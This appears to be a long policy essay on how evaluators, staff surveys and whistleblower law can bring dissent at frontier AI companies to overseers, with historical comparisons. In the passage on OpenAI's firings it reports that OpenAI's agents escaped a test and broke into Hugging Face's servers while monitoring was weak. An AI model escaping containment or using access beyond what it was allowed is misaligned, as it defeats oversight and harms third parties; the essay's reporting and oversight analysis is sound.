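| Four-company exercise, February to March | Internal models, their written reasoning and other non-public evidence | Any non-public evidence it did not approve, and its own withdrawal |
| Review by Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Any passage, or the whole review |
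| Study of research acceleration, August to October | Internal data and interviews with staff | Any non-public information, though METR could say that something was missing |
| Embedded team, announced in October | Internal tools and systems, nearly as freely as Anthropic's own risk team | Certain sensitive findings |

In every row the company keeps some control over the evidence. What has changed most is its control over the conclusions.

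### METR's assessment of November 5

METR's study of research acceleration is the first published test of what outsiders can learn by questioning staff. It is an imperfect test of the new terms, because nine of its eleven weeks came before Anthropic announced them.

METR staff worked on the estimate from August 12 to October 29. They did the work of about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens to use its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

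The data covered the computing power Anthropic used for training, its headcount, its staff's use of AI, and benchmark scores for models it had not released. METR also saw Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. The forecasts are especially relevant because Anthropic's threshold depends partly on them. Brinsa highlights the dates when each model became available to most employees. With those dates, METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones and see progress that outsiders would have missed.

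The access exceeded METR's expectations, but it had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor got to, so it had to rely on the company's records of what they could do. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems.

METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's recent pace is double the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. But when METR included models from all developers in its benchmark analysis, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either earlier scores had understated Anthropic's progress or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The confidence interval around the main figure of 1.9 doesn't help show which is right, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of which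 models to include.

METR told its readers that its team was not unanimous about the central estimate. This was a good precedent, because an outside assessor can hide a disagreement behind a single number as easily as a company can. But the disclosure did not reach much of the wider public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) introduced the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's narrower claim applied only to well-specified tasks, whose results someone can grade.

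Anthropic's redactions removed most of METR's best evidence. Mowshowitz writes that this included the analysis of what might stop research from accelerating further. The public can read METR's conclusion that it found no obvious bottleneck but can't follow the reasoning behind it. METR did publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

### What the public learned about Anthropic's researchers

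The public learned that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share of the speed-up because METR asked them, without anyone having to resign, leak a document or file a dissent.

One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. The cause matters because Anthropic's threshold is met only if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling. Sam McCandlish, who oversees the policy that contains the threshold, agreed publicly that AI was speeding up research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

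The published account gives little detail beyond that. Readers can't tell from two remarks whether one person or half the department supported the hiring explanation. The staff's estimate that the best internal model made them 12 times faster came from emoji polls on Slack, the company's chat system. METR treated it as very loose evidence. An average of 12 could mean that everyone said 12, or that half said four and half said 20. Slack also shows who chose each emoji, so later voters could see their colleagues' answers.

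An assessor can detect a fairly common doubt by interviewing 15 employees. If one in ten of the relevant employees privately thinks the official judgement is wrong, 15 people picked at random from a large staff will include at least one doubter about 79% of the time. If only one in 20 has doubts, the chance falls to 54%. These figures assume that the assessor asks all 15 the question and that they all answer honestly. The figures do not apply if management chooses whom the assessor meets.

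Outsiders have since joined the argument about AI's share. METR guessed about 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it below half, using a model in which progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

In this model, doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times faster, and doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. A company whose researchers have sped up has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and Tadepalli argues that METR's estimate credits AI with some of the progress that came from this extra computing power. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, but Tadepalli's argument is about the computing power used for experiments.

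A share somewhat below half might still count as "substantial" under Anthropic's policy, so Tadepalli could be right without changing the conclusion about the threshold. But it's hard for outsiders to judge how strong the objection is. Even Anthropic's researchers and METR's staff, who have seen relevant evidence, were uncertain.

A better version of the exercise would ask every interviewee the same few questions and publish all the answers. METR could have asked, "What is the chance that the threshold has already been crossed?" and reported that, say, nine people gave figures below 30%, four gave figures around 50% and two gave figures above 80%. Knowing that two of 15 researchers gave figures above 80% probably wouldn't help a rival train a better model. The spread of opinion might reveal a little about how the company was doing, but much less than benchmark scores or training methods would.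 The terms of access could therefore bar the company from redacting staff estimates, as long as the assessor removed anything that identified a person.

### Whether such assessors are independent enough

Some critics doubt that outsiders can be much of a check on a company that hosts them. Anthropic chose METR, provided its desks and could refuse its requests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks more broadly whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that the executive making the proposal runs the company currently winning the race.

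Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems financially independent, since it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could afford to lose Anthropic's free tokens. It is less independent when it comes to access, because no donor can give it Anthropic's internal data. METR also gets access and tokens through partnerships with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If it published something harsh about one of them, the others might reconsider their own arrangements.

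METR's conduct so far is somewhat reassuring. When Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had told investors only that it might soon meet the threshold, METR published its view that the July models had plausibly already crossed it. But this was a fairly mild test, since METR agreed that the danger from those models was low. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR wanted to publish a finding that a model about to go on sale was too dangerous to release. In the meantime, METR could report how many of its requests a company had declined, which would make a gradual loss of access visible.

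Friendship may be harder to guard against than money. AI safety is a small field, and an evaluator who spends months in a company's office may come to like the people there or want a job with them. Banking has the same problem, and the US Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 barred senior examiners who had been responsible for a bank for a substantial time from taking a job there for a year after supervising it. AI evaluators could accept a similar rule and rotate between companies.

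Rotating embedded assessors has a drawback, because their familiarity with the company also makes them useful. Someone who has been there for six months knows which team to ask and can recognise an evasive answer. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Having a second organisation check the assessors' work would probably do more good than constantly replacing experienced people.

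METR is small for the work people now expect of it. It spent two and a half people's time for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's time, on a single question at a single company. A team of six is an improvement, but it will have to keep up with Anthropic's regular risk reports and the models released in between. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, a consulting firm, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. More evaluators would help only if at least one were assigned to find out what staff think, because otherwise each may assume that another is doing it.

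Each new evaluator is also another organisation that attackers can target. METR (2026) described two security incidents that year as near misses. In March attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes nobody got sensitive information in either incident. Supplying evaluators with company equipment, as Anthropic does, could reduce the risk if the most sensitive data never leaves the company's systems.

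METR's lack of legal power is the problem it can do least about. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* said that METR did not mean to claim "to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability", and that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude because it had run some informal pilots. METR's access has grown greatly since then, but it still can't make a company answer a question or delay a release.

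Congress has the power to demand answers, and the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that it subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz took up the idea after METR's assessment came out. A subpoena and an embedded assessor would work better together than either alone. Legislators can compel a company to hand over documents but may not know which ones to ask for, and METR's table of what it could and couldn't discuss would give them a good start. They could also hear the evidence in a closed session, which would address much of Anthropic's worry about its competitors.

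### What other companies have accepted, and what a law might require

No other developer among METR's partners is known to have matched Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. According to Anthropic, it and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company could meet a pledge worded that way by paying for a week of tests without letting the testers speak to its researchers.

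OpenAI has gone somewhat further, but only on how it monitors its own AI agents. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks inside the company testing that monitoring. Anthropic had let a METR employee do similar work for three weeks in the spring. Such visits let outsiders examine one system closely, but leave them less time to find out what the staff disagree about. METR tentatively plans to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026, and it could add questions about staff opinion without asking for access that the companies haven't already granted to somebody.

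In June 2026, Anthropic's framework *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed requiring frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. By November, its chief executive was proposing considerably broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). That legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would give the government power to block risky training. It would also make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

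A legal duty would answer much of the complaint about goodwill, since a company could no longer dismiss its evaluators after a bad report. The waiting period would give an evaluator time to interview staff before the company acted on its own judgement. But much would depend on how the law was drafted. If the company could still pick the evaluator, it would tend to pick an agreeable one, so a regulator should make the choice or at least approve it. The evaluator should choose whom to interview and speak to them without a manager in the room. The company's board and the regulator should receive the evaluator's unredacted report, even when the public gets a shorter one.

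The law would also have to protect staff who answer questions. An evaluator with a legal right to interview a researcher will learn little if the researcher can lose her job for what she says.

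## The view that each employee should be free to take a dissent outside

Supporters of the fifth view want to protect a researcher who takes her doubts to an overseer, whether or not anyone asked for them. Managers can ignore an objection, leave it out of a report or decline to let an assessor in, but a researcher with the right to approach a regulator herself doesn't need their cooperation.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

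Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this case in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak duties to share this with governments, none to share it with the public, and financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments can supervise the companies properly, they wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But broad confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the company itself. All four signatories who then worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

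They asked companies to accept four principles:

- No agreement should forbid criticism of the company over risk, and no company should punish such criticism by withholding equity an employee has already earned.
- Staff should have a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- Staff should be free to raise concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
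- If the other routes have failed, a company should not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about a risk.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, one of the signatories, separates trade secrets, which a rival could use to copy a system, from everything else a company calls confidential. For example, an employee can report that managers openly say in meetings that they don't care whether a system makes fair decisions, without revealing how the system works. Saunders also suggests that the independent organisation could announce, without giving details, that it had received several concerns about an issue and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly.

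Companies have since moved furthest on the first principle. When Daniel Kokotajlo, another signatory, left OpenAI, he refused to promise never to criticise it, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law offered him little protection. Google DeepMind's staff were still contesting a similar clause in November 2026. It applies even after they leave, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which relays a Washington Post report. Google said it did not plan to enforce the clause against former staff and had begun dropping it from new contracts, but it had not changed the old ones. One employee said that if the clause is not enforceable, its purpose is basically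 to intimidate people.

Progress on internal channels is harder to judge because companies have published little about them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Call on AI Companies* (2025) found that only OpenAI, of the six companies it examined, had published its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic said in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) that it expected to share more soon. One question in that survey was whether companies' policies cover credible safety concerns when no rule has been broken. Dissenters usually have concerns of this kind, so employees should first check whether a policy covers them.

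### Why whistleblower law fits disagreement badly

Most whistleblower laws were written for employees who see their employer commit fraud or break some other rule and tell the authorities. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that California's general statute protects workers who report a violation of a law or regulation. An employee who disagrees with an official judgement often has no violation to report. Suppose one of the 16 people in Anthropic's survey had put the chance of Claude Opus 4.6 replacing a junior researcher at 45%, and thought "very low" was the wrong description of the risk. She would have been accusing her colleagues of a mistake that broke no law.

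Some statutes also cover dangers that break no law. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) recommends the standard in the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". This helps an employee who thinks a model could help someone make a weapon, but does much less for one who thinks research has sped up by a factor of 2.2 instead of 1.9. If an Anthropic employee had agreed with METR that the July models had plausibly crossed a threshold but posed little risk, that dissent would have been important, but the employee would have had no such danger to report.

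Lawmakers could instead protect reports that a company has broken its own safety policy. Bullock and Arnold object to making such a breach a condition of protection, because it would give companies a reason to write weaker policies.

Trade secret law has a similar gap. A 2016 federal statute gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reveals secret test results to show that her colleagues misread them may have no immunity.

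### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, partly fills these gaps. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties.

The law's new protection applies to "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that nobody yet knows how many people this covers. Depending on how broadly the definition is read, it could include everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team. The definition excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models. Earlier drafts were broader, and the San Francisco Public Press reports that legislators weakened every major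 part of the bill before the governor signed it.

Covered employees may report two things. The first is a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The risk that a model will help human criminals mount a cyberattack falls outside the definition, however large the attack.

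The second, which is more useful to a dissenter, is a violation of the act's transparency rules. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large ones must follow their own published safety frameworks. Any employee, covered or not, can report a violation under California's general law. Someone at Anthropic who thought "not yet by a factor of 2" was misleading could have tried this route. But the act excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and many official judgements that turn out to be wrong meet that test. The employee would be protected if she had reasonable cause to think the statement broke the law, but she would have to make that legal judgement before she spoke.

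The statute, as published by FindLaw, protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response. At least once a quarter, the company must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. This partly closes a gap in Anthropic's own policy, which doesn't guarantee staff a way to complain to the board about the chief executive. However, the channel is for reporting dangers and violations, so a company may decide that it doesn't cover a complaint about a poor forecast.

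If an employee sues, she must first show that her disclosure contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. This standard favours employees, and the court can also award legal fees and order the company to stop the alleged retaliation while the case continues. The state's penalty is only $10,000 per violation, a negligible sum for a large developer.

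It is less clear what the attorney general would do with a report. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the office has no clear mandate to intervene where nobody has broken the law. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, argue that the act places a heavy burden on individual employees, and the weak duties on those who receive reports support their argument. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of reports, so the public will at least learn whether anyone is using the law.

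### New York, the European Union and Congress

The other main laws and proposals differ mostly in what a person may report.

| Law or proposal | What a dissenter could report | Who could report it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Covered employees; any employee for a breach | In force since January 2026 |
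| New York's general whistleblower law | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or a breach of law | Employees, former employees and many contractors | In force; the RAISE Act adds no protection of its own |
| EU whistleblower directive | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act | Workers, contractors, former staff and people who help them | Extended to the AI Act in August 2026 |
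| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or a breach of federal law | Employees and contractors | A bill, introduced in May 2025 |

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It will help dissenters mainly by creating legal duties that employees can report a company for breaking. New York's general law on such reports also has no threshold of 50 casualties.

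The European rules require a breach. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee who thinks an assessment was badly wrong can argue that the company has breached its duty to assess. That may be easier than showing that 50 people are in danger. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these obligations, opened an online tool that lets people report anonymously, in any official EU language, and receive follow-up questions. The directive also protects someone who goes to the press if the authorities don't act in time or the danger is imminent. It is uncertain how much any of this helps a researcher working for an American company in San Francisco.

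Senator Chuck Grassley's federal bill would cover the whole United States and stop employers from using contracts to waive the protection. In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) support the bill partly because aviation, nuclear power, mining and food safety already have their own whistleblower laws. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to widen the proposals before it.

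Congress could also remove protection. According to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance*, the Senate draft that stalled in July 2026 would have pre-empted state law, and Senator Amy Klobuchar said she and Senator John Thune would move the bill right after the August recess. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal a state statute. If Congress passed a broad pre-emption clause without the Grassley bill or something like it, employees could lose SB 53's protections with no federal replacement. Exempting employment law from the clause would avoid this.

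### The firings at OpenAI

None of these statutes clearly protects an employee who talks to an outside evaluator, and a dispute at OpenAI soon showed why that matters. On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea". Later that month, OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, which includes a pledge to work with outside evaluators. Two days later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Koch and two co-authors give this chronology in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026). Koch is a partisan source, since he campaigns for AI whistleblowers and helped write several of the other works discussed here.

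The two sides disagree about why the three were fired. Korbak had been a point of contact for METR when it investigated an incident in July, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident, because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then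 worked at Redwood Research.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. If the three researchers did pass on information carelessly, OpenAI had a legitimate complaint. But other employees have to decide what to tell evaluators without knowing what is allowed, and the three said they feared the firings had already discouraged open disagreement. SB 53 wouldn't help them much if they told only people at METR or Redwood, since neither is on its list of recipients. Legislators could add accredited evaluators to that list, and companies could meanwhile state in writing which subjects staff may discuss with them.

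On October 29, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the firings. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their letter also said two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI didn't mention these warnings in its August 31 reply to an earlier letter from Congress, and the lawmakers cited The New York Times for them. So legislators had questioned the company directly and still had to learn from a newspaper that staff had objected.

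### The State Department's Dissent Channel

Two US government bodies have procedures for dissent that require no accusation of wrongdoing. The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, a year after an employees' protest against the invasion of Cambodia leaked to the press. Diplomats can use it to disagree with a policy without a supervisor's approval. The Policy Planning Staff, the secretary of state's in-house strategy office, passes each message to senior officials and must send a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbid reprisals, but staff may not publish their messages.

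Officials who must reply to a dissent don't have to agree with it. In April 1971 the US consul general in Dacca, Archer Blood, forwarded a dissent by 20 Americans against their government's silence about the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. The policy stayed the same, and the Nixon administration moved Blood out of his post. In June 2016, 51 officials called for military strikes against the Syrian government to make it respect a ceasefire. Their message leaked within days, and President Obama did not change his policy. The Syrian case is like the disagreement between Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, because the dissenters and their superiors knew much the same facts but wanted different things done.

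The cable from Kabul on July 13, 2021 was closer to a risk assessment. About two dozen embassy staff warned that Afghan forces could collapse quickly and urged the department to speed up its evacuation plans. The Taliban took the city on August 15. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, said he had read the cable and replied to it, and officials said some of its recommendations were already under way. The channel had therefore gotten a good warning to the secretary in time for him to act on at least part of it.

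The public learned of the cable from the Wall Street Journal four days after Kabul fell. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee demanded it, the department resisted, arguing that disclosure would discourage future dissent. In 2023, after a subpoena, it let the committee's leaders read the text with the names covered. An AI company could agree from the beginning to let a regulator read dissents with the names covered.

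The channel depends on diplomats trusting that a dissent won't end their careers. In 2025 the State Department made "fidelity" a criterion for promoting Foreign Service officers, and defined it partly as carrying out government policy. The rule against reprisals can't do much to reassure an officer who suspects that a promotion panel will count a dissent as a lack of fidelity.

### Differing professional opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

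The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, has a procedure better suited to technical judgements. Since 1980 its staff have been able to file a "differing professional opinion" against an established position of the agency. Under the directive that the NRC revised in 2015, it works roughly as follows:

1. The employee first tries to settle the matter informally, then describes in writing the agency's position, the objection to it and what could happen if nobody acts.
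2. A programme manager checks that the submission qualifies.
3. A manager appoints a panel of three people who had no part in the original decision. The employee proposes candidates for one of the places.
4. The panel interviews the employee, agrees with him or her on a statement of the issues, and writes a report.
5. A senior manager decides and gives written reasons. The agency aims to reach this point within about 120 days.
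6. The employee can appeal to the NRC's top staff official.
7. When the case is over, the employee can ask the agency to publish the file, with sensitive material removed.

A separate procedure covers documents still in draft. An employee who won't sign off on one can write a "non-concurrence", and the employee's reasons and management's reply stay with the document.

Michael Peck's case shows the kind of dispute this process can handle. In 2013 Peck, formerly the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that new evidence about nearby earthquake faults put the plant outside the terms of its licence, and that it should shut down until its owner proved it could withstand the shaking. The agency's experts thought earlier analyses already covered the danger. Much of the argument was about what the licence required, as arguments at AI companies are often about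 what a threshold means. The panel rejected Peck's view, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. But anyone can now read both sides, and Peck didn't have to accuse a colleague of misconduct to get an answer.

Employees who have used the review process have mixed feelings about it. A 2018 NRC staff study of reprisals found that some people who had raised differing views believed that doing so had harmed their careers, and that fear of this kept others quiet. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and managers working to that deadline may have less patience with a four-month review.

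An AI company could copy most of these steps but would need a faster timetable, because Anthropic, for example, might publish its next risk report before the 120 days were over, and the disputed judgement would then be out of date. A company could give the panel two or three weeks and, if the objection would change a release decision, delay the release until the panel has answered. The board should receive the final decision and the dissent in full. The dissenter should decide whether to publish, as at the NRC. The company should be able to remove secrets but not the conclusion.

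### What employees said openly in 2026

Some AI company staff have gone public without waiting for a procedure. In February, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned with public warnings (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). The largest collective statement came on July 28, when 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

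The letter was important, but hardly a dissent. Its signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it. Altman says in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI helped shape its language. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown but did not ask for one now. The essayist Brendan McCord complained that the letter "secures agreement at an altitude where the main disagreement disappears", since Anthropic wanted a federal evaluator to be able to block releases and OpenAI didn't. Coordinating an intelligence estimate can hide disagreement in the same way.

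The statements that followed Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September were more revealing. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two people still at Anthropic then backed parts of his account. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned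 they are".

Legislators and voters could learn a good deal from this, because people with detailed knowledge told them, without revealing trade secrets, that current employees were alarmed as well as former ones. Marks's remark about seniority would matter to a board, which mostly hears from senior people. A company could check it with an anonymous survey that recorded each person's job grade.

But nobody learned much about any particular official judgement. Hubinger had co-written the 2025 internal review that accepted a "very low" risk from Claude Opus 4, which doesn't contradict his 10%, because the review covered a single model and his estimate covers the next ten years. When he and Marks posted, Anthropic had already admitted in its private risk report that research might have sped up by more than a factor of 2. Neither mentioned this, and doing so would have disclosed confidential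 information. An employee who wants to dispute the evidence usually needs a private route to someone who is allowed to see it.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that protected employees would leak secrets. The Institute for Law & AI grants that a law protecting every disclosure about a model would let a company learn a rival's methods by hiring one of the rival's employees, and that published details of a dangerous capability could help someone misuse it. Wilson and colleagues reply that employees can often report a finding without revealing the method behind it. An employee can say that a model failed a safety test without saying how the company trained it, and can show the sensitive evidence to officials alone. Bullock and Arnold suggest a government office with secure procedures for such reports. Its staff would need enough expertise to understand the reports, and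 most governments would have to hire people who have it.

Critics can also say that employees who take a dissent outside are unrepresentative. They are likely to be more alarmed than their colleagues, more financially secure, or about to leave. If 20 employees out of 1,000 contact a regulator, the regulator doesn't learn what the other 980 think. This is a good reason not to count reports as votes, but the regulator shouldn't ignore them, since it can ask the other 980, or a sample of them, the same question. Reports from people who think the company is exaggerating a danger should have the same protection, though fewer employees will probably feel strongly enough to make them.

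Supporters find it hardest to answer the objection that the individual suffers for a benefit that goes to everyone else. Legal remedies arrive late. Wilson and colleagues describe the case of John Barnett, who reported safety problems at Boeing. The federal investigation of his complaint took nearly four years. His deposition began three years after that, and he killed himself before it was finished. Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove such a firing was retaliation.

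Anonymity helps, but if only a dozen people have seen a test result, their manager may guess who reported it. Employees are better protected when several of them report the same concern. Wilson and colleagues note that the Boeing whistleblowers didn't know about one another, so each faced the company alone. An independent body could accept sealed reports and open them only when a second employee had filed one about the same judgement. This would be too slow for an emergency and wouldn't help an employee who was the only one to notice a problem. It would suit disputes over thresholds and forecasts, where several people usually have the same evidence and each may wrongly think nobody else has doubts.

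## Whether readers take notice of a recorded dissent: Iraq, 2002

A printed dissent helps only if the overseer who receives it takes notice. If overseers usually skip dissents, companies should put less effort into printing them and more into appointed opponents, outside interviewers and protection for employees who go directly to a regulator. The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons is an unusually well-documented test of whether overseers take notice. Three parts of the US government recorded dissents in it ten days before the Senate voted to authorise a war, and two official inquiries later examined how the agencies produced it.

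Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for the estimate in September 2002. Estimates usually take months, but the agencies finished this one in about three weeks, on October 1.

### The dissents and where they stood

The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the summary at the front of the estimate, begins with the agencies' claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They added that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked.

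The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed about the nuclear programme. It accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making "at least a limited effort" to acquire the means to build them. But it did not see "a compelling case" that Iraq had an "integrated and comprehensive" programme, and it would not predict when Iraq might have a bomb.

INR and the Energy Department, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, also disagreed with the majority about some high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Energy thought the tubes were too narrow and too thick-walled for that, and were more likely for rockets. According to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the Silberman-Robb WMD Commission's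 2005 report, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this size to make one weapon a year, but it was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. Energy pointed out that no country pursuing a bomb had ever run so many centrifuges. INR added that Iraq had done unusually little to hide the purchases.

The third dissent came from the head of Air Force intelligence. The majority thought a small Iraqi drone was probably meant to spread biological agents. The Air Force thought its size strongly suggested it was meant for reconnaissance, although it could in principle carry such agents.

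All three dissents were in the key judgements. The opening paragraph referred readers to INR's view, which appeared at the end of the section. Energy's dissent was one sentence in brackets, after the majority's statement that the tubes and other purchases were "compelling evidence" of a nuclear programme. The Air Force's dissent was in a separate note.

INR's dissent on another claim was harder to find. On page 24, the agencies wrote that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure uranium ore". INR called the reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but its comment was on page 84, in an annex about the tubes.

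### What "most agencies" left out

The agencies attributed the majority view on the tubes to "most agencies". The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) identified four agencies in that majority. Two of them, the National Security Agency and the agency that handled satellite images, collected intelligence but did not analyse evidence from every kind of source. The agencies that did such analysis split evenly, with the CIA and DIA holding the majority view and Energy and INR dissenting.

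A careful reader in October 2002 would have found experts on each side, so trusting the specialists would not have settled the question. Energy knew most about centrifuges, but the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center was the official expert on conventional weapons, and it thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. The center was wrong. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in a rocket Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and the center's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known that rocket's dimensions.

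The agencies in the majority also had incompatible reasons for thinking that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The CIA and DIA would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. Energy dismissed the tubes but thought the other evidence was enough. A reader who accepted Energy's view of the tubes, and the CIA and DIA's view that the other evidence was insufficient, would have agreed with INR, whose conclusion all three agencies had rejected.

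The Department of Energy may also have had reasons beyond the evidence for supporting the majority. One of its analysts told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't restarting its programme, though the analyst also said nobody had applied political pressure.

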